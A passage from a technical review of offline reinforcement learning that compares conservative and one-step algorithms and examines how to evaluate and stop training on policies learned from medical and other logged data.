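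Kumar and colleagues object that BCQ stays too close to the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy chose among the four insulin doses at random. A policy that always gives the best dose has a KL divergence of log 4, or about 1.39, from that behaviour, which is the largest value possible here. A tight limit on the divergence would keep the new policy nearly random, even though the data cover every dose well. (With only four doses, BCQ would mostly escape this problem, since ten proposals include any given dose 94% of the time. The objection matters more for continuous actions with many dimensions.)

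Their own method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), approximates the threshold rule from the theory section and so allows any reasonably common action. The policy maximises the lowest of several value estimates subject to a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\text{MMD}(D(s),\pi(\cdot|s))\big]\le 0.05$$

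Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two sets of sampled actions differ. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. Constraining MMD would force the two distributions to match if it were computed from many samples, but with only four or five, it barely distinguishes a distribution from a uniform one over the same range, so the policy can shift its probabilities within that range.

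Each dataset in the experiments contained a million transitions from simulated robots. The learning curves show the average return of five runs, measured every 1,000 gradient steps.

| Behaviour policy | Plain actor-critic | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Often does well | Does poorly | Beats the average return in the data |
| Partly trained | Far below BEAR | Often no better than imitation | Best by a large margin |
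| Near-optimal | Fails | Does well, close to imitation | Matches the near-optimal policy |

These results support the diagnosis, especially on the near-optimal data, where the plain method failed and both restricted methods succeeded. The form of the restriction also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with KL divergence, the value estimates often diverged on two of the three robots they tested, and even a carefully tuned KL version earned less reward than the MMD version.

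Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that BEAR's performance sometimes still gets worse in long runs, and they suggest looking for an early stopping rule. One possible reason for the decline is that the constraint applies only on average across states. An MMD of 0.5 in a tenth of the states and 0 in the rest would satisfy the limit of 0.05, but the policy could still take unfamiliar actions in the states that matter.

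The remaining decline could also have a different cause. An action with a behaviour probability of 10% is well supported by BEAR's standard, but in a state with 20 records it appears only about twice, so its value estimate can still fit noise. The network's features can also deteriorate during long training, and bootstrapping errors can accumulate, even if every action is supported. BEAR's learning curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that restricting actions doesn't make it safe to train indefinitely.

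### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the values. It adds a penalty to the usual squared loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{CQL}} = L + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D(s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum. Reducing it lowers the highest action estimates, while the last term raises the estimates of recorded actions. The two effects cancel for an action that is as common in the data as its estimate would suggest. For an overrated action with few or no records, the lowering effect mostly prevails.

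With $\alpha = 1$, the fully trained table for the earlier one-state example has values of about 1.01 for the common action and −3.2 for the rare one, so the greedy choice is correct. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.009 would be enough to make it correct.

The same penalty can also reject a good action. Suppose that, in 1,000 records, one action appears 900 times and always earns 1, while another appears 100 times and always earns 3. With $\alpha = 1$, CQL values them at 1.21 and 1.12 and picks the worse one. It picks the better one only if $\alpha$ is below 0.9. More records in the same proportions wouldn't help, because with $\alpha$ fixed the penalty depends on each action's share of the records, not on their number. The count-based penalty from the theory section, 3 divided by the square root of the number of records, would lower the better action's value only from 3 to 2.7.

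Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained CQL for a million updates at several values of the penalty weight $\alpha$, on a task in which a simulated robot arm rearranges two cubes. They also measured the share of the policy's actions that fell outside a region containing 95% of an imitation policy's actions. That share was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, while the success rate peaked at $\alpha = 10$. Even stronger penalties lowered the success rate without bringing the actions any closer to the data.

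Lin and colleagues think that an excessive penalty brings all the values so close together that the network can barely distinguish between actions. This happens in the small example, where the gap between the actions' values shrinks from 2 to less than 0.1. However, Lin and colleagues measured the region in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, which can miss differences in other directions.

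A stronger penalty doesn't guarantee a stable run either, as plain CQL's collapse in the DR3 robot experiments showed.

### Learning values only from recorded actions

A third approach never asks the network about an unrecorded action while learning values. In its simplest form, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed in 2021, the algorithm first learns the behaviour policy's own Q-function and then improves on that policy once. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, write the SARSA loss for the first stage as

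$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s',a')\sim D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $a'$ is the action recorded in the next state and $\bar Q$ is the target network.

This loss doesn't include the new policy, so the policy's choices can't affect the targets, however far it moves from the data. An overrated action therefore can't raise the values of the states before it. The values are still learned by bootstrapping, but they estimate a fixed quantity rather than the value of a policy that changes with them.

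A drawback of the one-step method is that every value assumes the behaviour policy will take over again after the next action. Suppose one action earns 5 and ends the episode, while another leads to a state where the behaviour policy earned 10 in a tenth of its visits and 0 in the rest. Ignoring discounting, SARSA values the second action at 1, so the one-step method chooses the first. Repeated improvement would correctly value the second action at 10.

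A single step of policy improvement can still fail. In the tandem experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, networks trained with SARSA produced policies whose performance collapsed when any action was allowed. One-step methods therefore also have to keep the final policy close to the recorded actions.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) tries to recover the repeated improvement while still using only recorded actions. It learns a second function $V(s)$, which estimates a high value among the actions recorded in a state, and uses it in the target:

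$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big], \qquad L_V=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big|\tau-\mathbb{1}(x<0)\big|\,x^2\Big], \quad x=\bar Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. The table shows this for the state with the lucky reward and the state on the second route above.

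| τ | Lucky record (should be 1) | Second route (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 5.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.20 | 9.17 |
| 0.999 | 2.05 | 9.91 |

Raising $\tau$ lets IQL learn from rare good actions, but if $\tau$ is raised far enough, IQL also learns from rare flukes. It can distinguish the two only by how often they occur.

### Turning values into a policy

After learning the values, these methods need a rule for extracting a policy from them. Park and colleagues trained each Q-function once and then compared three rules:

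- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions, giving each a weight of $e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$.
- DDPG+BC maximises $Q(s,\pi(s))$ plus an imitation term, so it can move to actions between or slightly beyond the recorded ones.
- SfBC samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest value.

The study included 15,488 training runs across all its tasks, with different amounts of data for learning the values and for training the policy. Each score below is the mean over those amounts and eight random seeds.

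| Task | Values | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| | SARSA | 56 | 61 | 50 |
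| Walker2d | IQL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| | SARSA | 79 | 84 | 81 |

With DDPG+BC, one-step values did better than IQL in four of the six tasks. The maze, which has long routes and a reward only at the goal, was the important exception. The behaviour policy's values were useless there under every rule, as the two-route example would suggest.

Changing the rule for extracting the policy often affected the score more than changing the method for learning the values. On the exploratory walker data, a different extraction rule roughly doubled the score, while switching between IQL and SARSA changed the DDPG+BC score by only 2 points. A value curve can therefore look good even when the policy is poorly extracted.

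AWR can overfit in its own way, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate the policy's training. A record with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts as much as about 3,000 records with a weight of $e^2$. With strong weighting and only 100,000 transitions, Park and colleagues saw severe overfitting in the policy's loss on held-out data. Longer training could make such a policy worse even if every value were correct.

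They recommend DDPG+BC in all cases. Later results make that advice look too strong.

### One large step or several small ones

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, use "step" in a different sense from the one-step method. They mean one update of a policy under a limit on how far it may move from a reference. TD3+BC takes one such step from the recorded actions, with the loss

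$$-2T\,\bar Q(s,\mu(s)) + \frac{1}{n_a}\,\|\mu(s)-a\|^2,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's action, $\bar Q$ is the rescaled value estimate, $n_a$ is the number of action dimensions and $T$ sets the size of the step. Their alternative trains a chain of $K$ policies, each with a step of size $T/K$. The first stays near the data, each later one stays near its predecessor, and only the last one acts. The table shows average scores after a million updates on nine simulated robot datasets.

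| Total step size T | One policy | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| 12 to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

Much of this gain came from the smaller step size. Only the first policy supplies actions for the training targets, so in a chain of four, the first policy and the value network amount to an ordinary TD3+BC run with a quarter of the step size. In the middle range, the last policy scored 9.1 points above the first, which puts the first at about 70.8. So of the 38 points gained over a single large step, roughly 29 came from the smaller step and 9 from the later policies. At total step sizes from 12 to 20, the later policies added nothing.

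This fits the original diagnosis well. Choi and colleagues found that the first policy's actions were closer to the recorded next actions than those of TD3+BC with the full step size, while the last policy's moved further away. It can apparently help to be cautious about which actions enter the targets and somewhat bolder about which ones to carry out. But Choi and colleagues don't show that the chain's values are more accurate, and they chose the ranges of $T$ after seeing the results.

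Their experiments with IQL test extraction more cleanly, because IQL's values don't depend on the policy. On expert data for two robots, a single AWR policy kept a high return at $T = 1.5$, but longer chains of policies collapsed. The rule similar to DDPG+BC failed there even with one policy. So on narrow expert data, moving too far from the recorded actions ruined the policy even though it didn't affect the value targets.

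### Ranking actions when the policy runs

Lin and colleagues train one network purely to imitate the data and another to estimate values, and neither influences the other's training. When the policy runs, the imitation network generates $N$ actions and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is the SfBC rule, but here any method can be used to train the value network.

Across 30 goal-reaching tasks, the average success rate with IQL values was 47.9% for a jointly trained policy and 68.5% without joint training. An ordinary Q-learning critic, which has no protection against overrating unfamiliar actions, still averaged about 61.5%. Overrated actions may therefore do less damage if the policy is not trained to choose them.

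The comparison favours the new method, however, because Lin and colleagues chose the best $N$ for the IQL critic separately for each task, from six options, using the average over the same five seeds. On a puzzle task, when they let the jointly trained policy choose among several proposed actions, its success rate rose from 32.0% to as much as 71.6%. The separately trained version peaked at 78.2%, but with standard deviations of about 8 to 11 points, that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from choosing among several actions at run time rather than from separating the training.

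The runs on the two-cube task differed only in the number of proposals. The TRL method in the table learns values by combining shorter routes into longer ones.

| Proposed actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with IQL values | 5.3% | 69.3% | 77.1% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| Success with TRL values | 5.3% | 19.5% | 26.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.2% |

The networks are the same in every column, so neither longer training nor bootstrapping can explain the fall after four proposals. Taking the maximum over more proposals makes choosing an overrated action more likely. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar actions, which an imitation network occasionally produces, but ordinary errors in the values of familiar actions would have a similar effect.

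### States the data never reached

A policy can reach unfamiliar states even when its actions stay close to the data. Park and colleagues measured this problem by comparing the policy's actions with an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited. They did this for IQL on six tasks while the agent continued to learn online.

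In many of the tasks, online experience reduced the error in the states the policy visited, while the errors on the training and held-out data stayed flat. The error in visited states was the best predictor of the return. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already choose actions about as well as they can in familiar states, and that the remaining losses come from unfamiliar ones.

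A flat error doesn't prove that the policy had nothing left to learn in the recorded states, because several actions can be equally good and the comparison uses only one expert. The experiment also starts after offline training has finished, so it can't show whether behaviour in unfamiliar states gets worse during a long offline run.

One remedy they tried almost reverses the usual caution. When the trained policy runs, it shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises the value estimate:

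$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This remedy improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks. The value estimates were evidently still useful, at least for small corrections, in states where the policy had gone wrong.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, ask whether heavy pessimism makes it harder for a policy to cope with new environments. They argue that how the pessimism is distributed matters more than its amount. Subtracting 10 from the value of every action in a state leaves the greedy choice unchanged, but subtracting 1 from the best action alone may change it.

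In the test task, a two-jointed arm has to reach the center of a circle from a shoulder placed anywhere on that circle. A network learned to reproduce pessimistic values at four shoulder positions and was then tested at others. In one version, the pessimism was the same at all four positions, matching the task's rotational symmetry, while in the other it differed between them. The best possible return is about 1.

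| Largest underestimate | Test return, symmetric pessimism | Test return, asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

For infinitely wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size can provably leave the policy optimal in new environments, provided the values of the best and second-best kinds of action stay far enough apart. In real offline training, a method becomes more pessimistic wherever the behaviour policy left gaps in the data, and the resulting pattern of pessimism rarely matches the symmetry of the task.

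In a second experiment, IQL trained on data from only one shoulder position. When the data mixed good and poor behaviour, its test return was 0.34. Adding rotated copies of the states to the policy's training raised this to 0.68, and a loss that directly penalised different outputs for rotated states raised it to 0.96. These gains depend on knowing the symmetry in advance, and Weltevrede and colleagues tested only this one simple task.

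### A case against explicit pessimism

Ni and colleagues remove the penalty altogether. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, implements the Bayesian approach described in the theory section. It trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset, picks one at random for each imagined episode, and trains an agent with memory on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

NEUBAY uses long imagined episodes instead of a penalty to prevent overestimation. If the target adds up $H$ imagined rewards before using a value estimate, that estimate has a weight of $\gamma^H$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Long episodes therefore greatly reduce the effect of errors in the value estimate, but they increase the effect of errors in the models. To limit model errors, NEUBAY stops each episode when the models' predictions differ more than they do at any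 recorded state-action pair.

When imagined episodes had to stop as soon as disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile on the recorded pairs, they became much shorter, and the average score on 12 simulated robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Value estimates in the failed runs were far above the actual returns. This supports the usual account that overestimation is the danger, but the experiment also shows that a penalty on unfamiliar actions isn't the only solution.

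The next table groups the scores by dataset and adds VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance, and each figure is an average across three robots.

| Dataset | CQL | VIPO | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 14.0 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Training history of a partly trained agent | 69.5 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Partly trained policy | 62.8 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
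| Partly trained policy and expert | 100.3 | 113.6 | 115.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 83.6 | 80.1 |

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using returns from the real environment. This is common in these benchmarks, but a purely offline user can't do it. Stopping an episode when the models disagree is also cautious, although it doesn't lower any reward.

Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average score, and a large one reduced it to 57.4. But results varied widely between datasets. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of 18 datasets with low-quality behaviour or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On Hopper data from a single partly trained policy, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

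## Medical records and other logs where the policy cannot be tried out

Researchers found most of the declines described so far by running the policy in a simulator or on a machine. A hospital can't do this, because it would have to give patients the treatments chosen at each checkpoint, including the bad ones, to find out which checkpoint to keep. Held-out records don't solve the problem either. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) explains that the records show only the outcome of the treatment the doctor gave, and the new policy may choose a different one.

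Suppose that, for some patient state, an early checkpoint recommends a dose that many patients took, and a later checkpoint recommends one that nobody took. The records would look the same whether the second dose is better or worse, so one cannot determine from them alone whether the true return rose or fell between the two checkpoints. The methods below fill this gap with assumptions. Unless somebody eventually runs the policy, one can only infer a decline.

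### Gaps in treatment records

Doctors choose treatments to suit the patient, so some patients almost never receive some treatments. von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings*, give the example of a patient with chest pain. The doctor orders a blood test, then uses the result to decide whether to order an invasive scan of the heart's arteries. Records from such a hospital would contain few scans of low-risk patients.

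The simplest check for positivity is to count how often each action occurs in the data. In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a tube-feeding policy on the records of more than 11,000 intensive care patients. They divided calories, protein and water into four levels each, which gives 64 combinations. Only 51 occurred in the data, so they removed the other 13 from the policy's options.

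That handles combinations nobody received, but not those missing only for certain kinds of patient. If 25 of 1,000 patients receive a blood thinner and all 25 have an irregular heartbeat, the drug's overall share is 2.5%, but the data contain nothing about its effect on patients with a regular heartbeat.

Counting treatments within each state is impossible when 102 variables describe a patient, as in *DeepEN*. The usual substitute is a model that predicts the doctor's choice from the patient's state. If the model gives a near-zero probability to a treatment the new policy recommends, the data probably don't support that recommendation. But the model's predictions are unreliable where data are scarce.

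A dataset can also pass every positivity check and still give misleading results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists sequential exchangeability among the conditions for a causal reading, which roughly means that the records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug more often to patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, the drug will look worse than it is.

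### Importance weights and effective sample size

One way to estimate a new policy's return is to give more weight to patients whose recorded treatments the policy would probably have chosen too. For a patient with $T$ decisions, the importance weight is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. Weighted importance sampling takes the average of the recorded returns with these weights. The effective sample size shows roughly how many equally weighted patients would carry the same information:

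$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 900 of 1,000 patients and drug B to the other 100. A new policy chooses each drug with equal probability. Each patient on A then has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each patient on B has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. If the new policy always gives B, only the 100 patients on B count toward the estimate.

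The table extends this to several decisions, with the same probabilities each time.

| Decisions per patient | New policy picks A or B equally | New policy always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 10 |
| 3 | 47 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | Usually no matching patient |

Positivity holds throughout, since doctors always had a 10% chance of choosing B. The sample shrinks because whole sequences of treatments have to match.

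Even when treatments are chosen completely at random, the data can contain no episodes that match the policy being evaluated. In a simulated sepsis task, Tang and Wiens used data from a policy that chose among eight treatments at random. A given sequence of five treatments then has a probability of one in 32,768, so 10,000 episodes will probably contain no match for a particular policy. They used the usual workaround, which is to evaluate a slightly softened policy that takes the original policy's action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the others. This keeps all the weights above zero, but the estimate is then for a slightly different policy.

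In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) calculated the effective sample size for a policy that chooses drugs to prevent further strokes. The data covered 44,894 patients in a Korean registry, with two decisions each. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, well below a common rule of thumb of at least 10%. One reason is that doctors prescribed the treatments unevenly, sending 58.9% of patients home on two antiplatelet drugs and only 1.7% on one.

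The largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$. The weights should average about 1 if the probabilities are correct, but this one alone raises the average over all patients to more than 20 billion. The estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices must therefore be far too low for at least some patients. A poor model of the behaviour policy can make the effective sample size unreliable too. The 93.6 figure is best read as a sign that weighting has failed here.

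### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these products of ratios. It keeps the policy fixed and learns its values with the same kind of regression as fitted Q-iteration, but the target averages over the policy's own actions instead of taking the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

After enough rounds, the average value over the recorded starting states is the estimate of the policy's return. The off-policy scores for the diabetes policies came from this kind of calculation.

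Evaluating a policy on separate records gives some protection against flukes. In the one-state example, evaluating the greedy policy on the training records would repeat the error and return 3 instead of 0. A fresh set of 901 records has about a 63% chance of containing the rare action, and a new outcome may contradict the lucky one in the training data. If the action is missing from the new records, the estimate is whatever the evaluation network extrapolates.

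State-action pairs missing from the data cause the same problem here as in training, because the target again uses their values. In the earlier example with values $w$ and $2w$, fitted Q-evaluation without records of the later pair would diverge just as Q-learning does. Tang and Wiens limit the targets to the range of possible returns, which stops the values from growing without limit, though they can still be wrong within that range.

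They tested how well different estimates rank policies in the sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true returns. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 96 networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and numbers of fitted Q-iteration rounds, from 1 to 32. The rank correlation with the true return, averaged over ten repetitions, was as follows:

| Method of scoring the 96 policies | Rank correlation |
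|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| A learned model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Importance weights combined with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The training run's own value estimates, or its temporal-difference error | Below 0.3 |

The last row matters most for early stopping, because a training run produces those numbers without extra computation. They were a poor guide even in a task with full coverage and short episodes. A separate evaluation did much better, but it needs its own series of networks for every candidate. To save computation, Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to narrow the 96 candidates to 24, then ranked those with fitted Q-evaluation. The policy chosen this way was about as good as, or slightly better than, the one chosen by applying fitted Q-evaluation to all 96.

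Even with a correlation of 0.89, fitted Q-evaluation may not be able to find the round at which a policy starts to get worse. Some of the 96 networks had only one or two rounds of training and may be easy to tell apart from the rest. The best candidate was often in the top five but not ranked first, which helps someone who can try out five policies but not a hospital that must pick one.

The main validation data also came from treatments chosen at random, which vary much more than those in real medical practice. With data from a near-optimal policy that took 10% random actions, policy selection was generally slightly worse. Even then, every treatment had a probability of at least 1.25% in every state the policy reached, and real records may have much poorer coverage.

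### An apparent improvement in stroke treatment

Rhee's test used real records from the Korean registry, described each patient by 421 features, and let the policy choose among six drug treatments. The final reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee compared the main algorithm, CQL, with four other methods, including BCQ, IQL and plain imitation, using the same reward for all five. None showed evidence of improving on the doctors.

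Over about 450 training runs, the value estimates read directly from the trained Q-functions were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. This agrees with the poor rankings in the sepsis simulator, but the registry data can't be used to tell which estimate is closer to the truth, because no patient was treated by the policy. Rhee also applies the ratio to estimated improvements over the doctors. These were close to zero under fitted Q-evaluation, and dividing by a number near zero easily gives a large ratio.

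Fitted Q-evaluation first suggested that CQL did slightly better than the doctors, but the result changed with the definition of the reward. In the table, "adjusted" means Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from the patient's pre-treatment condition. The early penalty applies when a patient gets markedly worse within 72 hours.

| Final reward | Early penalty | Estimated improvement | 95% interval |
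|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Raw | Raw | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Adjusted | None | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Adjusted | Raw | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

One point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167, so even the largest of these estimates is only about 0.06 points.

Rhee attributes the apparent improvement to confounding carried by the reward. Sicker patients tend to receive different treatments and to have worse outcomes, whatever the treatment does. Suppose two drugs work equally well, but doctors give one mostly to mild cases and the other mostly to severe ones. If the value network doesn't fully separate the effect of severity from the effect of the drug, the first drug will look better, and a policy that prescribes it more often will appear to beat the doctors. Fitted Q-evaluation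 on the same records can be biased in the same way.

The adjustment is a good test because a patient's predicted outcome is the same whichever drug the patient receives. Subtracting it can't change the true difference between two policies, so a real advantage should have remained. It can distort the estimates, though, and Rhee calculates that it might hide up to 27% of a real effect. Correcting for that would raise +0.0033 only to about +0.0045.

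The comparison is imperfect because the raw reward includes extra terms for death and for a very good recovery, which the adjusted reward leaves out. The intervals in the first and third rows also overlap widely, so those two rows alone are weak evidence of a drop. A second analysis supports the explanation. With disability after one year as the outcome, the estimated improvement fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 after adjustment.

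A standard sensitivity test did not detect the problem, which was in the reward, because it doesn't examine the reward. The test measures how strong an unrecorded influence on treatment and outcome would have to be to explain the result, and by that measure the +0.0101 estimate was robust. Rhee recommends running fitted Q-evaluation and checking the effective sample size, then checking the reward separately, before treating an improvement as real.

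In the feeding study, Tan and colleagues estimated a mortality of 18.8% under their policy, compared with 22.8% under the doctors. They first estimated the policy's return and then looked up the mortality of recorded patients with similar estimated returns. If the first step overestimates the return, the estimated mortality will be too low. They also found that patients whose doctors departed further from the policy died more often, after adjusting for age, sex, weight and severity. But doctors may feed patients unusually because of complications that those four variables don't capture.

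### Policies run in simulated patients

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds simulators from intensive care records to run policies learned offline. Each combines simple equations for the body's responses with a neural network fitted to one patient's history. In the sepsis task, a policy adjusts three treatments and is scored mainly on SOFA, a measure of organ failure on which lower is better. The researchers also tracked lactate, which rises in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

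The offline data came from policies rather than directly from doctors. The researchers trained one policy for each simulated patient by interaction, then recorded what it did. They used those records to train DQN and guarded CQL, which adds a penalty for state-action pairs far from the centre of the data. The table shows the results for ten test patients.

| Training records | Final SOFA, DQN | Final SOFA, guarded CQL | Time at safe lactate, DQN | Time at safe lactate, guarded CQL |
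|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient | 7.81 | 5.82 | 83.7% | 99.9% |
| Ten similar patients | 7.74 | 7.00 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 100 patients | 9.34 | 7.06 | 78.8% | 89.6% |

The policies that generated the data reached a final SOFA of 5.16 and kept lactate at a safe level throughout. Trained on the same patient's records, DQN did much worse than the policy it learned from, while guarded CQL came close. This fits the usual explanation that DQN overrates some actions, and here the poor performance was observed rather than estimated. Adding records from other patients didn't help, presumably because those patients responded differently to treatment.

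Running the policies also revealed dangers that don't show up in an average. In a second task, on low blood pressure, guarded CQL trained on 100 patients produced an average pressure of 77.6 mmHg, inside the target range of 65 to 80, but the simulated patients spent about 35% of the time below 65.

But the simulators have coverage problems too. A model fitted to one patient's history has to extrapolate to treatments that patient never received, using only its simple equations. A policy may therefore look safe only because the simulator is wrong. The policies trained on the same patient's data also had an advantage, because they were tested in the simulator that produced those data. And Wang and colleagues report one score per policy rather than learning curves, so the results don't show whether DQN performed better earlier in training.

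### A rise and fall in CQL's values

Without a simulator, one cannot use the perfect stopping rules that Fu and colleagues tried, and has to choose the stopping point from numbers available during training. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule for CQL that uses only the average value estimate over the recorded state-action pairs. If this average rises and then falls, they treat the run as overfitting and keep the checkpoint from the peak.

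The reasoning starts from CQL's penalty. In a table of values, its lowering and raising effects cancel when averaged over the data. The average estimate $f_k$ after round $k$ then changes by

$$f_{k+1}-f_k = \big[\bar r-(1-\gamma)f_k\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\max_a Q_k(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D(s)}Q_k(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average recorded reward. The second part can't be negative, because the best action's value is at least as high as the average recorded action's. The first part becomes negative once $f_k$ exceeds $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is the average return in the data.

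With an average reward of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that level is 1. If the average estimate has reached 2, the first part is −0.1. The average then falls only if the best action's value exceeds the recorded actions' by less than about 0.11 on average. A fall therefore means that the penalty has pushed down the values of the alternatives so far that hardly any looks better than what the behaviour policy did. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the policy will move back towards the behaviour policy and lose its improvement.

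This decline comes from too much pessimism, not from overestimating the value of actions. The calculation shows when the average can fall, but it doesn't prove that the policy gets worse at that moment; the evidence for that comes from experiments.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the rise and fall was clearest with only 50 or 100 recorded episodes, and the rule selected checkpoints close to the best. The researchers then trained CQL for a real arm to pick up an object and place it in a tray, using 200 episodes from a script that succeeded 35% of the time. The rule selected epoch 50, the first checkpoint after the peak. For comparison, they ran other checkpoints and a version with an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's features and limits how much they can encode.

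| Successes in nine attempts | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

This is direct evidence of a decline on a real machine, and the final success rate is about what one would expect if the policy had returned to the recorded behaviour. Nine attempts is a small sample, though. If two equally good checkpoints had 11 successes between them, the first would have at least 7 of them about one time in six. The fall from 7 to 2 is harder to explain by chance. With the bottleneck, the average value no longer fell, and three of the four checkpoints did well, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

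Stopping early would have been the wrong response for another robot, which was trained to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer. Its average Q-value never fell during training, but its training error stayed high. Kumar and colleagues interpreted this as underfitting and enlarged the policy network from three convolutional layers to nine. In 12 attempts at each task, successes rose from zero to nine with the lid and from zero to eight with the drawer.

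The guidelines are presented as heuristic and specific to conservative methods. The rule for choosing a checkpoint fails with ordinary Q-learning in the one-state example. The average value over the 901 records rises to about 1, then slowly to 1.002 as the network fits the lucky reward. Because the average never falls, the rule would keep the last checkpoint, where the greedy choice is wrong.

### Stopping on exploding loss or drift

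Other warning signs concern the training run itself. *Accelerating Detailed Routing Convergence through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Khan and Rovinski, 2025) uses two of them for a system that helps lay out the wiring on computer chips. The routing program draws the wires, finds where they break the design rules, and redraws them until no violations are left. A CQL policy sets four cost weights before each new attempt. The training data came from 5,782 routing runs on 17 chip designs.

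After every epoch, the system stops training if the value network's loss has grown a hundredfold or if the average squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones exceeds 1.0. It scales each weight to between 0 and 1 before measuring this distance. Otherwise, training continues until the estimated value of the starting state levels off.

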